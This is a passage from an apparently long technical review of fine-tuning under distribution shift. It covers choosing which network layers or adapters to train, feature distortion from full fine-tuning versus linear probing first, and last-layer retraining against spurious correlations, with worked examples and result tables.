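These results concern what each layer can represent, so they don't guarantee that training on a few examples will find the solution. Full fine-tuning can also represent both solutions. The first result doesn't cover many common corruptions. Pixelation is linear but can't be inverted, and random noise isn't a fixed transformation of the image, so a first layer can at best reduce the noise's effect. Lee and colleagues still got their best results on noisy images by tuning early layers, which the theory doesn't explain.

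### When full fine-tuning forgets

Another theorem gives conditions under which tuning the first layer beats tuning everything. It covers linear networks with a single hidden unit, where φ is the identity and the output is v(b·x), with v a number and b a vector of weights. The correct labels follow the same linear rule in both domains. Source inputs vary only in certain directions. Half of the target inputs come from the source, and the other half vary in directions perpendicular to those.

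The target sample must contain enough examples to cover the new directions but fewer examples than there are source directions. For two new directions, 74 examples give tuning the first layer a 95% chance of reaching zero target error, and full fine-tuning then has some error at every point in training if the source has more than 74 directions. The argument against full fine-tuning has three steps:

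1. Training changes b only in directions that occur in the target examples. Some source input xₛ is at right angles to all of them, so b·xₛ keeps its pretrained value.
2. That value gives the right answer only with the old v. If b·xₛ = 1.5 and v = 2, the output is 3, which is correct. If v moves to 2.2, the output becomes 3.3.
3. But v has to move. Full training keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, so if v stayed the same, b would have to keep its length. Its length along the new directions comes from random initialisation, and the chance that it is exactly right is zero.

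Tuning only the first layer avoids this problem because v is fixed and b can take any length. The theorem doesn't give the size of full fine-tuning's error, which could be tiny. The theorem also stops applying once the target sample covers the source directions, which is consistent with the advantage on CIFAR-10-C shrinking with more data.

### Choosing layers from their gradients

Trying every part requires one training run for each, plus labelled target images to compare the results. Lee and colleagues looked for a rule that works in a single run. Their best one, Auto-RGN, uses the relative gradient norm of each layer,

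RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights and θ is the weights themselves. The idea is that a layer with a large gradient for its size has more to learn from the target data. At every pass through the data, the method rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its value. If one layer has a gradient of norm 2 and weights of norm 10, its RGN is 0.2. Another with norms 1 and 100 has an RGN of 0.01. Dividing both by the larger value gives 1 and 0.05, so the second layer learns at a twentieth of the speed.

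Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but its average gain was only 0.8 points, whereas trying each part of the network and tuning the best one gained 2.8. The shortfall was greatest where tuning only the last layer worked best. On CIFAR-Flip, Auto-RGN reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for tuning the last layer, and on CelebA it did no better than full fine-tuning. A second rule, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between images, did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets and reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

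In *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) tested Auto-RGN on a change of both task and domain, adapting ImageNet networks to recognise seven instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Auto-RGN did slightly better than full fine-tuning, while training only the last layer did worse. Their method extends Auto-RGN by freezing the layers with the smallest RGN as training goes on, and it raised mean average precision from 95.4 to 96.2 with a ResNet-50. Part of that gain probably comes from training the new last layer alone for the first few passes, since results were worse without that step. In a typical run, the first layers and the last layer trained longest and the middle layers froze early. Both ends plausibly needed to change, because the videos look very unlike ImageNet photographs and the classes are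 new.

### All 35 combinations of three groups

A selection rule can look good only because many other choices would also have worked. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, checked this for a rule he had proposed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the gradients of its seven layer groups on the test images it misclassified. He then retrained the three groups with the largest gradients for 30 more epochs, which corrected slightly more errors than it caused. An earlier version of the paper presented this result as evidence that the rule picks the right layers.

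He ran the same procedure on all 35 possible sets of three from the seven groups. The network started with 453 errors on 10,000 test images. Updating the best set removed 18 errors and updating the worst added 20, a change of about 0.2 percentage points either way. The set chosen by gradient removed 7 and ranked 11th, so a random choice would do at least as well about 31% of the time. The normalization layer next to the input had the second-smallest gradient, yet it appeared in all three of the best sets.

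The ranking was still somewhat informative at its extremes. Updating sets that included the group with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while updating the other sets added 1.4. The worst sets consisted mostly of groups with small gradients, so the rule was better at identifying layers to leave alone than layers to update.

This experiment doesn't contradict the main result of Lee and colleagues. Its training and test images come from the same distribution, so there was no shift to correct, and the network was already 95.5% accurate. Tuning the last layer on CIFAR-Flip gained almost 8 points, roughly 40 times as much as the best of the 35 sets. Pasichnyk's rule also used gradients without dividing them by the size of the weights. But his check shows that a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence for a selection rule unless the comparison includes other sets of the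 same size.

Gradients have another weakness as a guide to shifts: their pattern may depend more on the network than on the data. Pasichnyk found that the same three groups ranked highest in networks trained with two different optimisers. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) divides each layer's gradient by the memory needed to train it. Less than a quarter of the layers accounted for half of the total for this ratio, and the pattern was similar across tasks and over time. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the ranking of layers by Fisher magnitude, a measure based on squared gradients, stayed largely the same while DINOv2 was trained on CIFAR-100.

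In the noise experiment, Auto-RGN gave the largest learning rates to whichever block Lee and colleagues had damaged, and it matched the accuracy of tuning that block alone. Gradients can evidently be used to locate severe damage confined to one block. Natural shifts are milder and spread over more layers, which may be why Auto-RGN recovered less than a third of the possible gain on real datasets.

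### A shift that the last layer cannot fix

In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) compared choices of which layers to update on a task outside image recognition. Their network replaces a compute-intensive simulation by predicting the air flow around a wing section from its shape and the flight conditions. They pretrained it on about 255,000 simulations of one family of wing sections and fine-tuned it on 1,000 simulations of another. In a second target, the simulations also modelled how smooth flow becomes turbulent, which the source simulations did not. The table gives the average error in predicted lift, so lower is better.

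| What they trained | Share of weights | New shapes | New shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| Normalization layers and last layer | 0.05% | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| A small added network, all else frozen | 5% extra | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Decoder (the upper half of the network) | 35% | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| All layers | 100% | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |
| All layers, from random weights | 100% | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |

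Tuning the normalization layers and the last layer did no better than training from scratch, for both targets and also when the 1,000 simulations covered many more wing shapes. Adding a turbulence model changes the correct output for the same input. This is an output-level shift in Lee and colleagues' terms, so one might have expected changing the last layer to work best. But the wing shapes changed too, so this isn't a clean test.

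The pretrained features were still useful, since the small added network recovered most of the benefit of full fine-tuning with every original weight frozen. Attaching it to a frozen network with random weights gave an error of 0.1117, far worse than training from scratch. Each figure comes from one sample of 1,000 simulations, so the small differences between the added network and the decoder mean little. Full fine-tuning did best in every case, though, and the experiments did not include fine-tuning the lower half of the network alone.

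### Low-rank adapters in language models

For large language models, the choice is often where to add trainable weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction UV, where U is tall and narrow and V is short and wide, so the layer uses W + UV. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000. Practitioners usually add these adapters to every layer.

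*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) compares ways of choosing 4 to 36 layers for adapters in a 36-layer model trained on instructions in Chinese. It scores them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or word piece, where lower is better. With 12 layers, a selection based on a short calibration run had a perplexity 25.0% lower than a random selection, 12.4% lower than the first 12 layers and 17.8% lower than the last 12. The gap to random selection was 4.10, which implies perplexities of about 12.3 for the selected layers and 16.4 for the random ones. Adapters in all 36 layers reached 5.75, so selecting layers well recovered only part of the performance lost by adapting fewer of them. The selection was also somewhat unstable, since 65% to 75% of the layers chosen in either of two runs with different calibration samples were chosen in both.

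*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports results more favourable to tuning fewer layers. Its method selects layers by how similar each layer's output is to its input, which requires no labels or gradients. On four models learning mathematical reasoning and code generation, adapters in the selected layers gave higher average scores than adapters in every layer or in randomly selected layers. The averages include tests of commonsense reasoning, an ability the models already had. Perplexity on the new data measures only how well a model fits them, so it improves with every added adapter. Tests of older abilities also measure the damage that extra training can do, and this difference in measurement probably explains much of the disagreement.

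Where adapters go within each layer matters too. According to *PLoP* (2025), the original LoRA work put them in the attention parts, a later study found that the feedforward parts sometimes work better, and another concluded that the best position depends heavily on the model and the task. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) weighs the error an adapter can correct and how well it trains alongside other adapters against the time and memory it uses. None of these studies sorts its tasks by kind of shift, so they don't test whether the pattern in image classifiers also holds for text.

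### Which part of a robot's network to adapt

The closest 2026 test of that pattern comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models have 93 million to 7 billion weights and distinct regions, such as a vision encoder, a language model and an action head. For each kind of shift, the researchers fine-tuned one region at a time on 20 demonstrations per task and measured how much its weights changed relative to their size.

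For each type of shift, the same region's weights moved most in all five models. Changes in lighting and colour affected the vision encoder most, reworded instructions affected the language model, and new objects affected the vision encoder together with the action head. On a second benchmark, the region that moved most matched the first benchmark in all 25 combinations of model and shift. How far weights move is an imperfect sign of what needs to change, because a large region can compensate for errors that arise elsewhere. But it agreed well with the improvement in the robot's success rate from fine-tuning each region, with a median rank correlation of 0.87.

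Syed and colleagues then used this pattern to distribute adapters. Their method uses ten unlabelled observations to estimate how much adaptation each region needs, by comparing the network's features with stored source features and by measuring gradients. It then gives more capacity to the regions that need more. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks in which appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed at once. The adapter methods have the same number of trainable weights except where noted.

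| Method | 7-billion-weight model | 93-million-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Adapters at random | 42.8% | 31.6% |
| Adapters in the leading region only | 56.1% | 41.5% |
| Equal adapters everywhere | 62.4% | 47.2% |
| Equal adapters, twice as many weights | 71.2% | 56.1% |
| Adapters distributed by estimated need | 73.4% | 57.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6% | 58.4% |

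Putting all the adapters into the leading region did worse than spreading them evenly. This case is the least favourable to tuning a single region, because every kind of input had changed. But real deployments often change several things together, and then a graded distribution of adapters seems safer than picking one block.

On a physical robot arm, the method helped most when only the wording of the instructions changed. With 3.1 million trainable weights, mostly in the late layers of the language model, it succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning of all 7.5 billion weights, 7 for equally sized adapters with about the same total size, and 5 without adaptation. In five scenes not used for training, the method succeeded 11 to 23 times out of 30 and full fine-tuning 2 to 11 times. Every method trained for ten passes, so full fine-tuning might have done better if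 stopped earlier. When other objects partly hid the target, the estimated need for adaptation was spread over many vision layers. The method succeeded 16 times, against 19 for both full fine-tuning and AdaLoRA, which redistributes adapter capacity during training. With 30 attempts each, that difference is too small to rank the methods.

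## Training the last layer first, or only the last layer

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network can improve accuracy on data like the training set but do worse than a linear probe on data that differ from it. A linear probe trains only the last layer, or head. They traced the damage to training good features together with an untrained head, and found that training the head before fine-tuning the whole network prevents much of it. Retraining the head can also correct a trained network that relies on a spurious correlation.

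### Better in-distribution, worse elsewhere

Kumar and colleagues started from networks with good general features, mostly ResNet-50s pretrained without class labels. They trained each network on a labelled dataset, then tested it on new images from that dataset and on images from a shifted one. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. They compared full fine-tuning from a random head, a linear probe, and LP-FT, which trains a probe and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. They did not use the shifted data to train or to choose settings.

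| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches to other styles (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar set of photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of objects) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images of other regions) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
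| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average of the six in-distribution tests | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Compared with the probe, fine-tuning raised in-distribution accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 66% to 59%. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. The probe's 7-point out-of-distribution lead over fine-tuning varied widely across datasets. It was 18 to 24 points on DomainNet and two difficult variants of ImageNet, and 2.5 to 6 points on five other shifts, while fine-tuning was ahead on the remaining two. The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap.

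### How fine-tuning distorts a good feature

A network with two inputs and one feature can show the mechanism. It computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature's weights and v is the head. The correct output is y = x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already found the right feature, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so b₁ = b₂ ≈ 0.707. All the training data lie on the x₁ axis, so the single example (1, 0) with y = 1 can represent them.

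A linear probe changes only v. It fits the example when 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414, and the network then computes x₁ + x₂ exactly. It correctly gives 1 at (0, 1), a point unlike any in training.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes the features as well. With very small gradient steps, it goes as follows:

1. The gradient for b₂ contains the factor x₂, which is 0 in training, so b₂ stays at 0.707.
2. The loss is r², where r = vb₁ − 1 is the error. Gradient descent changes v at the rate −2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate −2rv. So v² and b₁² both change at the rate −4rvb₁, and v² − (b₁² + b₂²) stays constant, as in Lee and colleagues' theorem. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1.
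3. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Putting b₁ = 1/v and b₂² = 0.5 into the constant gives v² − 1/v² − 0.5 = −1. The solution is v² = 0.78, so v = 0.88 and b₁ = 1.13.
4. At (0, 1) the network now gives vb₂ = 0.88 × 0.707 = 0.62, although the truth is 1.

Training has stretched the feature along x₁ but not changed it along x₂, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. The head fits the stretched direction and is too small for the other one. Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.88, so the output at (0, 1) never exceeds 0.62. The correct output there would require v = 1.414. Because of the conserved quantity, b₁ would then be 1.58, and the output at (1, 0) would be 2.24 instead of 1.

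If v starts at the probe's value of 1.414, the error is zero from the beginning, so both gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with k features, when the training data leave some input directions uncovered. At every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error L (the mean squared error) satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [(c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

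Here w is the list of true weights, ε is the error in the pretrained features, σ is the smallest mean square of the shifted data along any direction, and c is the cosine of the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from training. The bound depends on the starting head v₀ through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, where v* is the correct head. In the example, φ = 2, ‖w‖ = 1.414 and c = 0.707. With σ = 1 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.24, and the actual value of √L after fine-tuning is 0.38.

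The theory also explains the in-distribution results. When the pretrained features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning can adjust them to fit the training distribution, while a probe leaves them fixed. But Kumar and colleagues could only prove that LP-FT is safe when the features are perfect, and in that case the probe alone would be enough. The evidence for LP-FT with realistic features is therefore mainly experimental.

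### Distortion in real networks

On Living-17, fine-tuning moved a ResNet-50's features by an average distance of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. As the theory predicts, early stopping did not close the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and linear probing on shifted data. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on that data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

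The difference between 0.0188 and 0.0167 is small, and it doesn't appear everywhere. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) measured the same distances in CLIP vision transformers, which learn to match images with captions. On average, their features moved about as much for shifted images as for ordinary ones, and on DomainNet they moved more for the shifted images. LP-FT still reduced the movement. So the uneven stretching in the two-dimensional example may be only part of what goes wrong in a large network.

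*Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) gives better evidence that the features themselves get worse. It fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, raising ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.5%, and fitted a new probe to labelled sketches at several points during training. The probes became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, so a mismatched head can't be the whole explanation.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes the protection of features by probing first to the probed head's already accurate predictions and to its weights, which are larger than they were at the start. One plausible reason the larger weights help is that smaller changes in the features can then change the output by the same amount.

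### Poor features and small shifts

Fine-tuning is the better choice when the pretrained features are poor. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Fine-tuning reached 96% accuracy in-distribution and 71% out-of-distribution, compared with 92% and 66% for the probe. Fine-tuning also beat the probe under the small shifts to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where improvements to the features carry over.

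Corrupted images are another exception. In *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Ha, Jeong and Lee (2024) trained ResNet-50s on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For a network pretrained without labels, the average error was 30.2% with a probe, 21.7% with fine-tuning and 20.0% with LP-FT. With a CLIP ResNet-50, however, LP-FT had a higher error than plain fine-tuning (28.0% against 25.9%).

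### Batch normalization

In networks with batch normalization, LP-FT's second stage normalizes with the stored source statistics, because letting them drift would distort the features. Ha and colleagues point out that this gives up the benefits of batch normalization during training and can make gradients explode unless the learning rate is very small. At such a small rate, the head hardly changes after the probing stage, so it stays fitted to the features as they were before adaptation.

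Their remedy is to convert each normalization layer before training. They estimate the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of each unit on the new data, store them in place of the source values μₛ and σₛ, and compensate in the learned scale and shift:

γₜ = γₛσₜ/σₛ and βₜ = βₛ + γₛ(μₜ − μₛ)/σₛ.

The earlier unit has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the source, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 on dark target images. With γₛ = 1 and βₛ = 0, the conversion gives a new scale of 0.5 and a new shift of −1.5. A response of 1 then becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)/0.5 − 1.5 = −1, the same as before the conversion, whereas AdaBN would have changed it to +1. The conversion doesn't correct for the difference between the datasets by itself, but it lets training use statistics from the new data without a sudden change in the network's outputs.

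Ha and colleagues combine the conversion with a single training stage that uses separately tuned learning rates for the head and the features. The table compares this combined method, DAFT, with the alternatives. Segmentation scores are mIoU.

| Test | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 81.2% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Satellite images of other regions | 41.0% | 38.5% | 43.3% |
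| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 78.5% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 74.4% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

On Cityscapes, LP-FT was barely better than a probe (65.7%). On the satellite images it did worse than plain fine-tuning, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found that it did better. The two studies trained on different regions, and the earlier fine-tuning result varied a lot between runs, so the satellite results don't clearly favour either method. For a CLIP ResNet-50 moving from CIFAR-10 to STL, the conversion alone raised plain fine-tuning from 69.5% to 81.5%, while LP-FT without it reached 87.0%. Both the untrained head and the normalization layers seem to contribute to the damage.

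Other work protects the features directly. *Minimizing Embedding Distortion for Robust Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Shaked, Goldman and Shayer, 2024) adds a loss that keeps the fine-tuned features close to the pretrained ones, and reports significantly better out-of-distribution results on satellite images and face recognition. Probing first is still used. It is the first phase of *FACT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on a small, selected set of labelled examples. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) applies it to models that several clients train together and each then adapts to its own data. For a simplified linear model with perfect shared features, the paper proves that LP-FT on one client's data gives an average loss over all clients no higher than plain fine-tuning does.

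### Spurious correlations in the head

The head can also be the main fault in a trained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with datasets such as Waterbirds, in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. A network trained on this dataset does well on average but badly on those two groups.

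Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained features and discards the head. It then fits a new linear classifier on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group, using a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, the comparison method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

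| Dataset | Ordinary training | Head retrained (DFR) | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, misleading gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs, misleading negations) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, misleading mentions of identity) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, because the misleading clue does help on the common groups.

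These results imply that the features already distinguished the birds, but the head gave too much weight to the background. Suppose one feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A head with weights 1 and 2 gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and classifies it as a landbird. Setting the second weight to 0 corrects the prediction without changing either feature.

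Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with no mismatched images scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 94% on the grey-background ones. A network trained only on grey-background images reached 95.5%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO learns better features than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both models, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Group DRO's advantage therefore came almost entirely from its last layer.

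However, Waterbirds is an easy test of this idea, because ImageNet contains many birds and pretraining on it already supplies much of the useful information. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training its features on Waterbirds, fitted only a head to the balanced set. It reached 88.2%.

### The balance of the retraining data

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the head helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards their average on the training images but not on held-out ones. They found no strong sign of it on four benchmarks, even after training for three times as long as usual.

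They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage of training. Retraining the head gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. Its worst-group accuracy was similar to that of a whole network trained with the same balance. The earlier gains had come partly from a Waterbirds validation set that was more balanced than the training set, and partly from weak baselines.

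Some methods, such as AFR, rebalance without group labels. AFR weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The network mostly fails on minority groups, so this raises their share of the total weight. The retraining set also doesn't have to be exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the usual retraining sets with unbalanced ones of the same size, chosen by its own allocation rule. Four retraining methods, including DFR and AFR, kept or improved their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

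### When the features lack the information

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the features don't contain. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and made the digit a misleading clue to the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still let the network classify by the bottom half when it showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were mismatched, retraining worked for cars and trucks too. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network can learn a spurious feature quickly while hardly learning the useful one.

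Retraining the last layer only partly corrects a network's bias toward texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified images with conflicting shape and texture cues by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

In other networks, the same features carry both useful and misleading information. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining the head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without one from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some features that kept large weights responded to the lesion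 when it appeared alone and to the patch when there was one, and a linear head can only weight such a feature as a whole.

Earlier layers may still contain useful information that is missing from the last one, as the probes of middle layers suggested. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fitted the head on balanced data using features selected from all layers. Most of the selected features came from the late layers. Compared with DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on another set of skin lesions, although the second gain is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds it fell from 92.8% to 90.9%. They also tried retraining only the scales and shifts of the batch normalization layers on balanced data. This did worse than DFR on all three datasets, with a worst-group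 accuracy of 53.6% on the skin lesions.
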